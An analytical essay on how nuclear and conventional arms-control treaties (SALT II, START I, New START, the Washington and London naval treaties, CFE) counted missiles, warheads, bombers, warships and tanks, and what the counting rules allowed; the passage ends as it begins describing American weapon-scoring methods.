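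The Soviet Union had 2,348 missile launchers in 1979. To get down to 2,250, it would have had to dismantle about a hundred of them, plus one more for each heavy bomber it kept.

### How SALT II capped warheads per missile

Launcher ceilings alone would have repeated the mistake of SALT I at a lower level, so SALT II also limited how many warheads each missile could carry. An existing type of ICBM could have no more reentry vehicles than it had flown with by 1 May 1979. The highest number was ten, for the SS-18. Each side could also develop one new type of ICBM, which had to be light and carry no more than ten. Submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen, the number the United States had tested on Poseidon.

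A government might have evaded these caps by presenting a new missile as an improved old one, so the treaty defined what counted as a new type. A missile was new if it differed from any existing type in its number of stages, in the kind of propellant in any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. An ICBM with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg could therefore grow to 1,050 kg and remain the same type, but at 1,060 kg it would count as the one new type its owner was allowed. The treaty let governments fly an old missile with fewer warheads, even if that made it more than 5 per cent lighter.

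The design of the permitted new missile could still change during early testing. After 25 test launches, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its dimensions and weights could change by no more than 5 per cent.

A country could also get round the caps by rehearsing the release of more reentry vehicles than a missile carried in the test. A missile with MIRVs has a small powered stage, often called a bus, which aims and releases one reentry vehicle, then turns to do the same with the next. Engineers could put ten reentry vehicles on the bus, make it perform fourteen aiming manoeuvres, and learn most of what they needed to know about carrying fourteen. SALT II therefore counted the manoeuvres, whether or not the bus released anything. It exempted manoeuvres for releasing decoys only if they looked different from those for reentry vehicles. The treaty listed the SS-18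 with ten reentry vehicles, but Lowenthal notes reports that Soviet tests had prepared it to dispense fourteen.

The treaty also set minimum weights for reentry vehicles, because smaller warheads would let more of them fit on the same missile. Existing ICBMs with several reentry vehicles could not carry lighter ones than they had already flown with. If a single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, that vehicle had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. Without this second rule, a large missile could have flown with one small warhead and unused room for others.

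Together, the rules set a maximum number of warheads that a country could have on its missiles. A country that placed all 1,200 of its MIRV launchers on submarines, with fourteen warheads on each missile, would have had 1,200 × 14 = 16,800 warheads. If it used its full allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, with ten warheads each, and put the other 380 missiles on submarines, it would have had 8,200 + 5,320 = 13,520. In either case, it could also have had up to 1,050 single-warhead missiles if it gave up its bombers.

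Nobody planned a force like that, and the ceiling was about twice what either side had in 1982, so it would be hard to call this disarmament. But the rules did replace an unlimited number of warheads with a finite one, which each government could calculate without seeing inside a missile. SALT II never entered into force, though, so the rules weren't fully tested until START I adopted most of them.

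### When overcounting began to cost something

SALT II listed Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles because the United States had once flown it with seven, though the Air Force had never deployed it with more than three. The difference did not affect the US total under the treaty, because each Minuteman III silo counted once toward the ceiling of 1,200 whether its missile carried two warheads or seven. The United States also promised, in a statement attached to the treaty, not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union had no means of checking the deployed missiles, but it could accept the promise because no limit depended on it.

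That changed when President Reagan proposed a limit on warheads in May 1982. Each side would have had at most 5,000 on ballistic missiles, with no more than 2,500 of them on ICBMs. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if negotiators kept the strict rule and counted every missile at its tested maximum:

| Missile | Number | Warheads deployed | Warheads at the tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
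| Poseidon | 320 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

At seven warheads apiece, the Minuteman IIIs alone would have gone far over the ICBM allowance. The Air Force could have kept 357 of them, carrying 1,071 real warheads, and no other ICBMs at all. (The SS-18 figure uses the reported fourteen dispensing manoeuvres, so it is higher than SALT II's own list would give.)

Lowenthal identified two perverse effects of the counting rule. If a missile counts as seven warheads however many it carries, its owner may as well load seven. A country that has to scrap launchers to stay under a warhead limit also gives an attacker fewer targets, which makes a first strike look more promising. Schelling's objection to low ceilings applies here with some force, because the number of launchers would have been driven down by the counting rule rather than by any decision about what kind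 of force is safest. But Lowenthal did not recommend dropping the rule. Without it, or inspections that neither government seemed likely to accept, adding warheads in secret would have been easy.

### START I: attribution and the 40 per cent rule

By 1991 the two governments had accepted inspections, which let them relax the rule. Under START I, the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, most existing types of missile were counted as carrying the largest number of warheads they had been tested with, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but Minuteman III was counted as carrying three. Pifer explains that this was safe because inspectors could open a missile and confirm that it carried no more warheads than it was counted as carrying. The Soviet Union could therefore check the promise the United States had made in 1979.

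For new types of missile the parties kept the test-based rule. A new missile counted at the largest number of reentry vehicles it had flown with, including any dispensing manoeuvres in which the bus released nothing. That left an opening. A government could build a large missile, test it with only three reentry vehicles, have it count as three, and keep the spare lifting power for a crisis. START I closed most of this opening with a minimum based on weight, known as the 40 per cent rule:

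minimum warheads attributed = (0.40 × throw-weight) ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 150 kg. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kg, and 800 ÷ 150 is 5.33, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads. It counts as five even if its owner has tested it with only three, but as eight if its owner has tested it with eight.

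The rule set a minimum count and did not measure how much the missile could lift. By weight alone, 2,000 kg is enough for thirteen such reentry vehicles if nothing is set aside for the bus and decoys. To use that capacity, a government would have to develop a way to release the extra warheads accurately, and the test flights would raise the missile's count. The rule covered new missiles that had one reentry vehicle or a front section that followed an existing design. If the front section was fundamentally new, the parties had to agree whether to apply the rule, and until they did, the missile was counted as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with. Each side could have only two types of missile with a fundamentally new front section.

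START I also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed ballistic missiles at 3,600 tonnes. American negotiators cared about throw-weight because the Soviet Union had so much of it. By Lowenthal's figures, Soviet ICBMs in 1982 could deliver about 4,500 tonnes in total and American ones about 1,000. The cap was a fifth below that Soviet total, and it covered submarine missiles too. It barely limited the number of warheads, since 3,600 tonnes is enough for 24,000 reentry vehicles of 150 kg each. It was useful because it forced cuts in the largest missiles, which had the most room for extra warheads.

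### Taking warheads off and getting credit for it

A country that removes warheads from its missiles will want its count to fall, but the other side will want to know how quickly the warheads could be put back. START I settled this by letting each country reduce the number of warheads attributed to its existing missiles by at most 1,250 in total, under conditions meant to make reversal slow or visible.

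Minuteman III had the most generous terms. Cutting all 550 of the missiles in Lowenthal's table from three warheads to one would have used 1,100 of the 1,250. But the Air Force had to destroy the platform that held each missile's reentry vehicles and install a new one, so restoring the old load meant making new hardware. The United States could cut no more than 500 warheads across all its other missile types, and no missile could lose more than four. If a missile lost more than two, its platform also had to be destroyed.

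The treaty also barred a country from deploying ICBMs of the same type but with different warhead counts at the same base, or such submarine missiles in the same ocean. An inspector at a base therefore had only one number to check for each type. Once a country had claimed a reduction on one of these other ICBM types, it could not give any new type of ICBM a higher count than the lowest count among its reduced ICBMs. The same applied to submarine missiles. Without this rule, a government could have taken credit for removing warheads from an old missile and then built a new one to carry them.

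The United States eventually removed many more warheads than START I would credit, so by July 2009 the treaty counted more than 5,900 American warheads when about 2,200 were deployed. By Pifer's figures, the treaty attributed almost 3,900 warheads to Russia, and most analysts thought it deployed 2,600 to 2,700. The overcount was by a factor of about 2.7 for the United States and about 1.5 for Russia, so the errors did not cancel out. The treaty count put the United States ahead by some 2,000 warheads when, by these estimates, it was behind by 400 or 500.

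The 50 empty Peacekeeper silos, at ten warheads each, accounted for 500 of the American excess. Most of the rest came from Trident missiles that counted as eight and carried fewer. (Bombers complicate the totals a little, because START I counted them below their capacity.)

The count was still a valid upper bound, since neither country had more missile warheads than the treaty attributed to it, but it was wrong about which country's force was larger on any given day. It was good enough for a government that wanted to know the worst it might face. However, it did not give credit for real reductions, which was mainly what the United States wanted by 2009.

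### New START counts what is on the missile

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile, so two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers. This suited the US Navy, which varied the loads on its Tridents. The parties also dropped START I's separate ceilings on heavy and mobile missiles and its cap on throw-weight.

Each country declared its total every six months. The other could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, each covering one missile or three bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the host first handed over a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then chose which missile to check. So a host that had overloaded some missiles would have to lie in writing before it knew which one the inspectors would open.

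Suppose one missile in ten carries an undeclared warhead, and inspectors use all ten of their yearly visits on missiles. Their chance of finding at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and it rises to about 96 per cent over three years. If only one missile in a hundred carries an undeclared warhead, the chance in a year is below 10 per cent. Random inspection is therefore good at catching violations large enough to matter militarily, but it can easily miss small ones. This fits Pifer's standard of adequate verification, though it does not provide an exact count.

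The new method gave up something as well. START I's figure had roughly shown what a force could carry, and New START's showed only what it was carrying. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the American loads in September 2022:

| Missile | Deployed | Actual warheads | At START I's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident D-5 | 220 | 981 | 1,760 (eight each) |
| Minuteman III | 396 | 396 | 1,188 (three each) |
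| Total | 616 | 1,377 | 2,948 |

The last column is close to Pifer's estimate of what the United States could deploy after uploading, so the inflated START I number had been a fair measure of how far the force could expand. Under New START, only the launcher limits restrained that potential. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the ceiling of 800 included launchers without missiles because the parties wanted to stop either country from expanding its deployed force quickly.

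After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States had no inspections to establish the exact warhead count, but it could still rule out a large breach. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US State Department's later judgement on 2024. The department could not determine whether Russia had kept to 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have gone over by a small number for part of the year. It nevertheless had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

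### Uploading since the treaty expired

Both countries can now put warheads back without breaking any rule, and how fast they could do it depends on the weapon:

- Bombers are quickest. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its own in hours or days.
- Submarines take months. This is their estimate for Russia, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours uploading, reports the same for the American Tridents.
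- ICBMs take years, because crews must open the silos and rework the missiles one at a time. The institute's figure for Minuteman III is about three to four years.

How many warheads each country could add is less certain than how quickly it could add them. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent, but their own figures for 2026, 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and about 810 in storage, would allow an increase of only about 45 per cent. The United States has more in reserve. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a stockpile of 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and most of the others stored for possible uploading. Knox expects that both countries could double their deployed forces within a few years, which looks high for Russia unless it builds more warheads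 or brings back retired ones.

Neither government has announced that it is uploading. Russia says it will keep to the old limits. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the 400 American Minuteman IIIs still carry one warhead each. The Air Force told the site that it keeps the training and equipment to add more, but would not discuss how it deploys its forces. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described the decision as open, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. As late as October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the administration would be right to upload, which suggests that uploading had not visibly begun.

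This evidence is thin, and Kristensen and colleagues expect to become less confident in their estimates as the last treaty data get older.

### What flight tests could reveal

From SALT II onwards, the limits on what a missile might carry relied on countries needing to test missiles in flight before trusting them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before it counts as reliable, and that the United States could watch enough of them to establish what the missile could do. A country might hide or disguise one flight, but it could hardly hide the 20 or more needed for its own commanders to trust the weapon.

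Lowenthal explains that radar and other sensors could detect the release of reentry vehicles even when a Soviet test stayed over Soviet territory. Throw-weight was harder to determine, because analysts had to follow the missile from launch to reentry and work backwards from its performance. They relied on telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its own engineers during a test. The Soviet Union sometimes encrypted its telemetry. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two sides had to argue in their standing commission about whether a particular case did. START I replaced this standard with a near-total ban, because its rules on throw-weight and new types of missile could not work without the data.

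New START no longer had those rules, so it needed telemetry much less. It required each side to leave up to five tests a year unencrypted, and American officials said they did not need even these to monitor the treaty. Pifer reports that the Russian military wanted to share data from fewer tests because Russia was then developing two new missiles and the United States none. The Americans would therefore have learned much more than the Russians from an equal exchange.

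Flight tests are as hard to avoid now as they were in 1979. Russia planned to introduce the Sarmat, the successor to the SS-18, in 2018. On 12 May 2026 it announced a successful flight, the first known since April 2022, after what Kristensen and colleagues describe as numerous failures. Russia could not have relied on such a missile without testing it. Outsiders have followed the programme's troubles for years, so Russia could not have brought the missile into service unnoticed.

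A flight test, however, shows only what a missile can carry, not what its owner has loaded since. In March 2026, a month after New START expired, Air Force Global Strike Command launched a Minuteman III with two test reentry vehicles. The launch may have been a signal, but the command had flown the missile with three in 2023 and 2024, while the treaty was in force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*. The magazine incorrectly writes that New START had limited ICBMs to one warhead each. The United States chose that load to meet the treaty's overall warhead limit. Another Minuteman III flew on 17 November, just before the Shenzhen summit. Cook (2026), in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*, quotes the Air Force as saying that it had scheduled the launch years earlier.

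Neither country is publicly known to have deployed a missile with more warheads than that type had carried in flight tests. This bound held because a government that wanted to raise it had to test the larger load repeatedly, in view of its rival's sensors. But flight tests can't reveal increases that stay within the bound. The United States showed decades ago that Minuteman III could carry three warheads, so the Air Force could increase the load from one to three without a new flight for Russia to observe.

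## Bombers: can a treaty knowingly count less than the real load?

Negotiators knowingly set the bomber rules to count less than the real load, whereas the missile rules mostly overcounted. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles counted as one delivery vehicle under SALT II, as ten warheads under START I (for the first 150 such aircraft) and as one warhead under New START. These numbers were weights that reflected a view of how dangerous a bomber is compared with a missile. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's explanation of START I for the Senate, explicitly describes a "warhead" in the treaty as a unit of account rather than a physical object.

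### SALT II: one aircraft, one place

SALT II listed four types of heavy bomber, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Each aircraft counted as one toward the overall ceiling, the same as a missile launcher. Future types would join the list if they could do the job of a heavy bomber as well as these four.

The treaty would have counted every ballistic missile on a bomber if the missiles had a range above 600 km, though neither side had such an aircraft. A bomber carrying ten of them would have counted ten times, while the same bomber carrying 20 cruise missiles of that range counted once. No reason is given in the treaty, but the obvious one is speed. A ballistic missile arrives in minutes, while the cruise missiles of the time flew at about the speed of an airliner.

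A bomber that carried cruise missiles also counted toward the ceiling of 1,320, which it shared with launchers for missiles with MIRVs. In June 1979 the United States had 1,046 of those launchers and three such bombers. It could have raised the number of bombers to 274 without giving up any launchers. At 20 cruise missiles per bomber, that would have been 5,480.

SALT II also limited how many long-range cruise missiles bombers could carry. None of the four existing types could carry more than 20, and the average across all cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28. The average mattered only if a country built a new and larger carrier. For example, if the United States had 60 B-52s with 20 missiles each, it could have added at most 40 converted airliners with 40 each, for a total of 2,800 missiles on 100 aircraft. The treaty therefore counted each bomber as one but still set a maximum for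 what the whole fleet could carry.

### Aircraft that had to look harmless

Air forces use the same airframe for several jobs, so a tanker can look much like a bomber from a satellite. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as refuelling tankers. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which had to be visible to the other side's satellites and show that the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job. A fuselage with no bomb bay would qualify, but a stripe of paint would not, because paint doesn't change what an aircraft can do. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

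The standard was looser for a B-52 without cruise missiles. It still counted as a heavy bomber, but to stay out of the 1,320 it only had to look different from a B-52 that carried them. The difference did not have to indicate what the aircraft could do. The treaty exempted one aircraft by name, the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. It did not count in its existing form, and the Soviet Union did not have to alter it.

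These rules put the burden of proof on the owner. An aircraft that looked like a bomber counted as one unless the owner paid to alter it. Later treaties could relax this a little because they had inspectors. Under New START, the differences between a nuclear and a non-nuclear bomber could be visible only to an inspector on the ground, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

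### The Backfire

The hardest case was the Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. Western intelligence first saw a prototype in 1970. Stephen Croker, a US Air Force colonel, traced the dispute that followed in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980), a study for the State Department's training institute. He describes an aircraft that fell between the categories. It weighed more than twice as much as the American FB-111 and nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires about equally between its long-range air force and its navy, and the aircraft was well suited to attacks on Europe and on ships.

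Whether the Backfire could also attack the United States depended on assumptions about how it would fly. Croker gives a combat radius, the distance it could fly out and still return, of at least 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km). SALT II put the shortest distance between the mainland United States and the Soviet Union at 5,500 km. A Backfire could probably reach America if its crew did not plan to fly home, or if a tanker refuelled it. It had a refuelling probe, but the Soviet Union had no real tanker fleet. The American negotiators could not emphasize the probe much anyway, because their own bombers depended heavily on tankers and Washington wanted to keep tankers out of the talks. The first estimates Washington supplied therefore assumed no refuelling.

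American officials disagreed over whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber. In 1974 Henry Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 would count towards the ceiling that President Ford had just agreed with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Senator Henry Jackson wanted about 50 Backfires counted. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, spent seven hours with Pentagon experts and could not change their view that the aircraft was a heavy bomber. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then disagreed over its range, which persuaded the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that the American case was weak. Johnson also thought the demand was hopeless because the Soviet Union was already over the ceiling and would have had to scrap something else for every Backfire that counted.

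The two governments settled the matter outside the treaty. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfires a year. The BBC reported that he also pledged not to give the aircraft the range to reach the United States. President Carter replied that the United States was signing SALT II on the basis of these commitments.

Croker predicted that the United States, having conceded the point once, would find it very hard to reverse. In the START I talks it tried again to have the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, and failed again. The Soviet Union instead declared that it would keep no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and would not give them intercontinental range by refuelling or any other means. If counted, those 500 aircraft would have used up nearly a third of START I's limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles.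 *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, another of the US government's explanations, describes the pledge as politically but not legally binding, so the United States could have responded politically to a breach but would have had no claim under international law.

The pledge was weaker than a treaty limit, but it set a maximum number and didn't require the two sides to agree on what kind of aircraft the Backfire was. A count must either include or exclude each aircraft, and the evidence on the Backfire did not support either choice.

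### START I: cruise missiles at half price

START I limited warheads, so the negotiators had to decide how many to attribute to a bomber.

| Aircraft | Warheads counted | Most cruise missiles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 150 | 10 each | 20 |
| Soviet bomber with the same, first 180 | 8 each | 16 |
| Any such bomber beyond those numbers | As many as its type could carry | 20 (US), 16 (Soviet) |
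| Bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles | 1 each | None |

The first 150 American cruise-missile bombers therefore counted as 150 × 10 = 1,500 warheads, but at 20 missiles each they could carry 3,000. For the Soviet Union, 180 bombers counted as 180 × 8 = 1,440 warheads but could carry 180 × 16 = 2,880. The treaty thus left out up to 1,500 American weapons and 1,440 Soviet ones, which are roughly equal according to the official analysis. In practice the American gap would have been smaller, because some B-52s had equipment for only 12 cruise missiles.

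The reduced count applied only to the first 150 American bombers. Each one after that counted at its full load, so a B-52H of the version that could carry 20 missiles counted as 20 instead of 10. The United States accepted this limit to ease Soviet worries about undercounting.

Pifer explains that the discount came from the American side, which argued that bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and would have to get past air defences that no treaty limited. The lowest weight went to bombers without long-range cruise missiles, which fits the point about air defences because these bombers have to fly much closer to their targets. Schelling accused negotiators of neglecting qualities like these. Counting a slow weapon at half its load and a fast one in full lets a treaty that limits numbers also take account of the character of the weapons.

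The bomber counting rules also reflected American interests. Under the treaty's rules, the United States had about 2,350 bomber warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had about 850, so a discount on bombers helped the United States much more.

START I contained the undercount with several other rules:

- The maximum of 20 or 16 cruise missiles per aircraft was part of the treaty, and no cruise missile could carry more than one nuclear weapon. A rival could therefore work out the worst case.
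- No more than 4,900 of the 6,000 permitted warheads could be on ballistic missiles. Whatever room the bomber discount freed beyond that was of no use for missiles.
- A country could not base bombers that counted as one alongside bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, and it had to store those missiles at least 100 km from the former's bases. Otherwise it could have declared a bomber as one warhead and loaded it with 20 overnight.

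If the United States used its full allowance of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads, it had 1,100 left under the treaty's limit of 6,000. It could use these for 110 cruise-missile bombers, each counted as 10 warheads but able to carry up to 20 weapons. Its real total could then reach 7,100, so the treaty undercounted by up to 1,100, an amount both sides could calculate.

### How a bomber came to count as one

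New START counted the actual loads on missiles. Doing the same for bombers would have given zero, because they were normally kept unloaded. A leaked secret American cable, US Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), records one morning's argument over how to count bombers instead.

The American delegation wanted to count the bombs and cruise missiles stored at each bomber base. Inspectors would look into the bunkers, much as they did with silos. The Russians proposed counting one warhead per bomber, or zero, which a Russian delegate said would be very easy to verify. The Americans objected that hundreds of weapons could sit at the bases whatever the treaty count, that nobody would have a reason to reduce them, and that senators would ask about the "false picture" such a number gave.

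The Russians thought that the American method would mislead too. General Orlov said the United States might declare 100 weapons at a base when its bombers could carry a total of 800, with the rest in storage a thousand kilometres away and only hours from return. His concern had some basis, because under the Moscow Treaty the United States had lowered its own count by moving many bomber weapons from the bases to central storage, where they still existed. Orlov also suggested counting each bomber at the largest load it had flown in tests. Warner, the Pentagon official who led the American side at the meeting, replied that neither side could do that and stay within the 1,600-warhead limit then under discussion.

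The two countries had swapped positions since START I, when Washington wanted the discount and Moscow worried about undercounting. Now a Russian general called bombers slow weapons of secondary importance, and the Americans answered that crews could load them within hours. But after the treaty was signed, the US government defended the discount to the Senate much as Orlov had, saying that bombers are "not fast-flying, first-strike weapons".

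I doubt that the speed of bombers decided the matter. 

US officials told Kristensen, cited below, that Russia refused the American method to keep inspectors out of its storage bunkers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) suggests Russia may also have wanted to keep its Moscow Treaty practice of leaving these weapons out of the count. On either account, the decision to count each bomber as one warhead was based more on what Russia would let inspectors see than on any estimate of danger.

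### Did the freed room go to missiles?

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists supported ratification but called the bomber rule "fake". In March 2010 he applied it to the forces that existed then. The table's last column gives the treaty count twelve years later.

| | Kristensen's estimate of real warheads, 2010 | Same forces under the new rule | Left out | Treaty count, September 2022 |
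|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 | 1,461 at most |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 | 1,549 |

Kristensen's main worry was that the room left by undercounting bombers would go to missile warheads. Suppose a country has 60 bombers and keeps five weapons at base for each. Counting every weapon would use 300 of the 1,550 warheads allowed and leave 1,250 for missiles. Counting one per bomber uses only 60 and leaves 1,490 for missiles, 240 more. START I limited this shift with a separate ceiling on missile warheads, but New START had no such ceiling. Counting bombers leniently because they are slow could therefore allow more warheads on missiles, the fastest weapons.

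Other critics worried about the bombers themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the treaty had dropped START I's maximum of 16 to 20 cruise missiles per bomber, which let Russia legally deploy hundreds of warheads above the ceiling, and more if it built a new bomber. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* listed 60 American nuclear bombers in 2010. The treaty would count them as 60 warheads, but at 16 to 20 each they could carry 960 to 1,200.

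The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that satellites could still count the bombers, and that each side had learned from 15 years of START I what the other's could carry. It added that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more bombers. This reply is fair for existing aircraft but weaker for a new type. The argument from speed supports a discount but doesn't establish how large it should be, and Kristensen asked why the negotiators had chosen one weapon per bomber when START I had used ten.

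The forces the two countries kept do not show a shift towards missiles. In 2010, US missiles carried nearly 1,600 warheads (Kristensen's figure minus the 60 bombers). By September 2022, the United States had 1,377 warheads on 616 missiles. The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers left room for at most 84 bombers, so its total count was at most 1,461, at least 89 below the limit of 1,550. Russia's count, nearly all of it missile warheads, fell by about 190 over the same period. Kristensen had expected this because Russia was retiring old missiles faster than it could use the extra room.

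The rule may still have let both countries keep more missile warheads than a full count would have allowed. Russia was one warhead below the limit in 2022, so if its stored bomber weapons had counted, it would have had to remove missile warheads or move the bomber weapons elsewhere. Warner expected the United States to keep at most a few hundred weapons at its bomber bases. Adding 300 to its 1,377 missile warheads would have put it 127 over the limit. But the negotiators settled the limit and the counting rule in the same talks, and they might well have agreed on a higher limit if the rule had been stricter.

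## Tanks, aircraft and warships: does a cap on numbers shift rivalry into quality?

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to limit warships by weight and gun size. The treaty measured weight as "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. A battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, and each country had a ceiling on the total tonnage of its battleships. There was no ceiling on total cruiser tonnage, so a country could build as many cruisers as it liked if none displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches.

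The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, at a time when many were about half that size and had 6-inch guns. All five signatories then built cruisers up to the limits, because a smaller ship would probably lose to a rival's full-sized one. Some of the new ships were secretly over the limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the number of 8-inch cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and separately limited the total tonnage of cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns. After Japan left the treaties, it replaced the guns on each Mogami with ten 8-inch ones.

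Substitution is a shift of effort from the quantity a treaty caps to a quality it leaves free. Navies that could not build more battleships built the largest cruisers allowed, and when they had used up their allowance of those, they put more guns on the next smaller class. Similarly, under SALT I, both sides put more warheads on a fixed number of launchers.

The CFE Treaty of 1990 looks even more open to substituting quality for numbers than the naval treaties, which at least set a maximum size for each ship. The CFE Treaty limited how many tanks an alliance could have, but not how good each tank could be.

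### What counted as a tank

Under the CFE Treaty, a battle tank was a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 mm that could rotate 360 degrees. Every vehicle that met this definition counted equally, so a Soviet T-55 designed in the 1950s counted the same as an American M1A1 from the 1980s.

| Category | What counted | Ceiling for each alliance |
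|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | As above, plus new wheeled vehicles that otherwise met the definition | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets, and versions of them used for reconnaissance or electronic warfare | 6,800 |
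| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and a built-in system for aiming them | 2,000 |

A minimum weight gives governments a reason to build vehicles just below it. A 16-tonne vehicle with a tank gun would not have been a battle tank, but it would still have counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", a class that covered other armoured vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 mm. The negotiators also wrote a general description of a tank, based on its firepower, mobility and protection, and gave it priority over the numbers. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the Senate with a detailed official analysis, explains that the parties could then agree to treat a vehicle with a smaller but more effective gun as a tank. They had already agreed that Italy's wheeled Centauro, then under development, would count as one.

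The treaty came closest to weighting quality in its rules for armoured combat vehicles. Personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles both carry a squad of infantry, but a personnel carrier usually has only a machine gun, while an infantry fighting vehicle has a cannon of at least 20 mm. Each alliance could have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, and all of them could be personnel carriers. No more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament vehicles combined, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament vehicles. Tanks and artillery had no such tiers, so a mortar that a few soldiers could tow counted the same as a launcher that fired twelve large rockets in a minute.

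The treaty did limit where the weapons could be and how many could be ready for use. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, but only 16,500 could be in active units, and the rest had to be in storage. Only 7,500 of the active tanks could be in the central zone, which ran from the Low Countries to Poland and Hungary. No single country could have more than 13,300 tanks, a limit that in practice affected only the Soviet Union. A surprise attack depends heavily on having many ready tanks near the border, so the limits on location and readiness addressed that danger without anyone having to judge a tank's quality.

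### Exemptions and look-alikes

Weapons still in the factory, in museums, or awaiting export or disposal did not count toward the ceilings. Police and other internal security forces could keep armoured combat vehicles outside the ceilings, but their tanks counted. To discourage governments from hiding weapons in the exempt categories, the treaty let the other parties demand an explanation if a country reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two consecutive annual reports.

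Armies also build ambulances, command posts and radio vehicles on the chassis of a personnel carrier. The CFE Treaty did not count these "look-alikes" if they had no gun of 20 mm or more and no room for an infantry squad, because its inspectors could look inside. Their owners still had to report them, except for armoured ambulances. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 21 types of look-alike for the American M-113 carrier alone. SALT II, by contrast, would have counted an aircraft that looked like a bomber unless its owner made it visibly different.

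Some exemptions were bargains. The White House analysis describes a Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun that met the size threshold for artillery and could fire at targets out of sight, but the negotiators left it out because it was inaccurate at this. They also excluded up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters of two special versions. Helicopters with only guns and unguided rockets did not count, so a country could take some kinds of attack helicopter out of the total by removing their ability to fire guided weapons.

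The five categories covered more than 240 types of equipment, including 24 types of tank and more than 100 types of artillery. When the 22 countries signed, they declared 201,005 items in all. A treaty that scored each type would have required the countries to agree on more than 240 scores.

### How American analysts scored weapons

Western governments had been trying to score weapons for years, partly to find out how badly the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) traces the main American method to an army analysis centre in the early 1970s. It used a weapon effectiveness index (WEI), which compared a weapon with others of its kind, and a weighted unit value (WUV), which compared one kind of weapon with another:

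unit score = (number of weapon 1 × WEI of weapon 1 × WUV of its kind) + (number of weapon 2 × WEI of weapon 2 × WUV of its kind) + …

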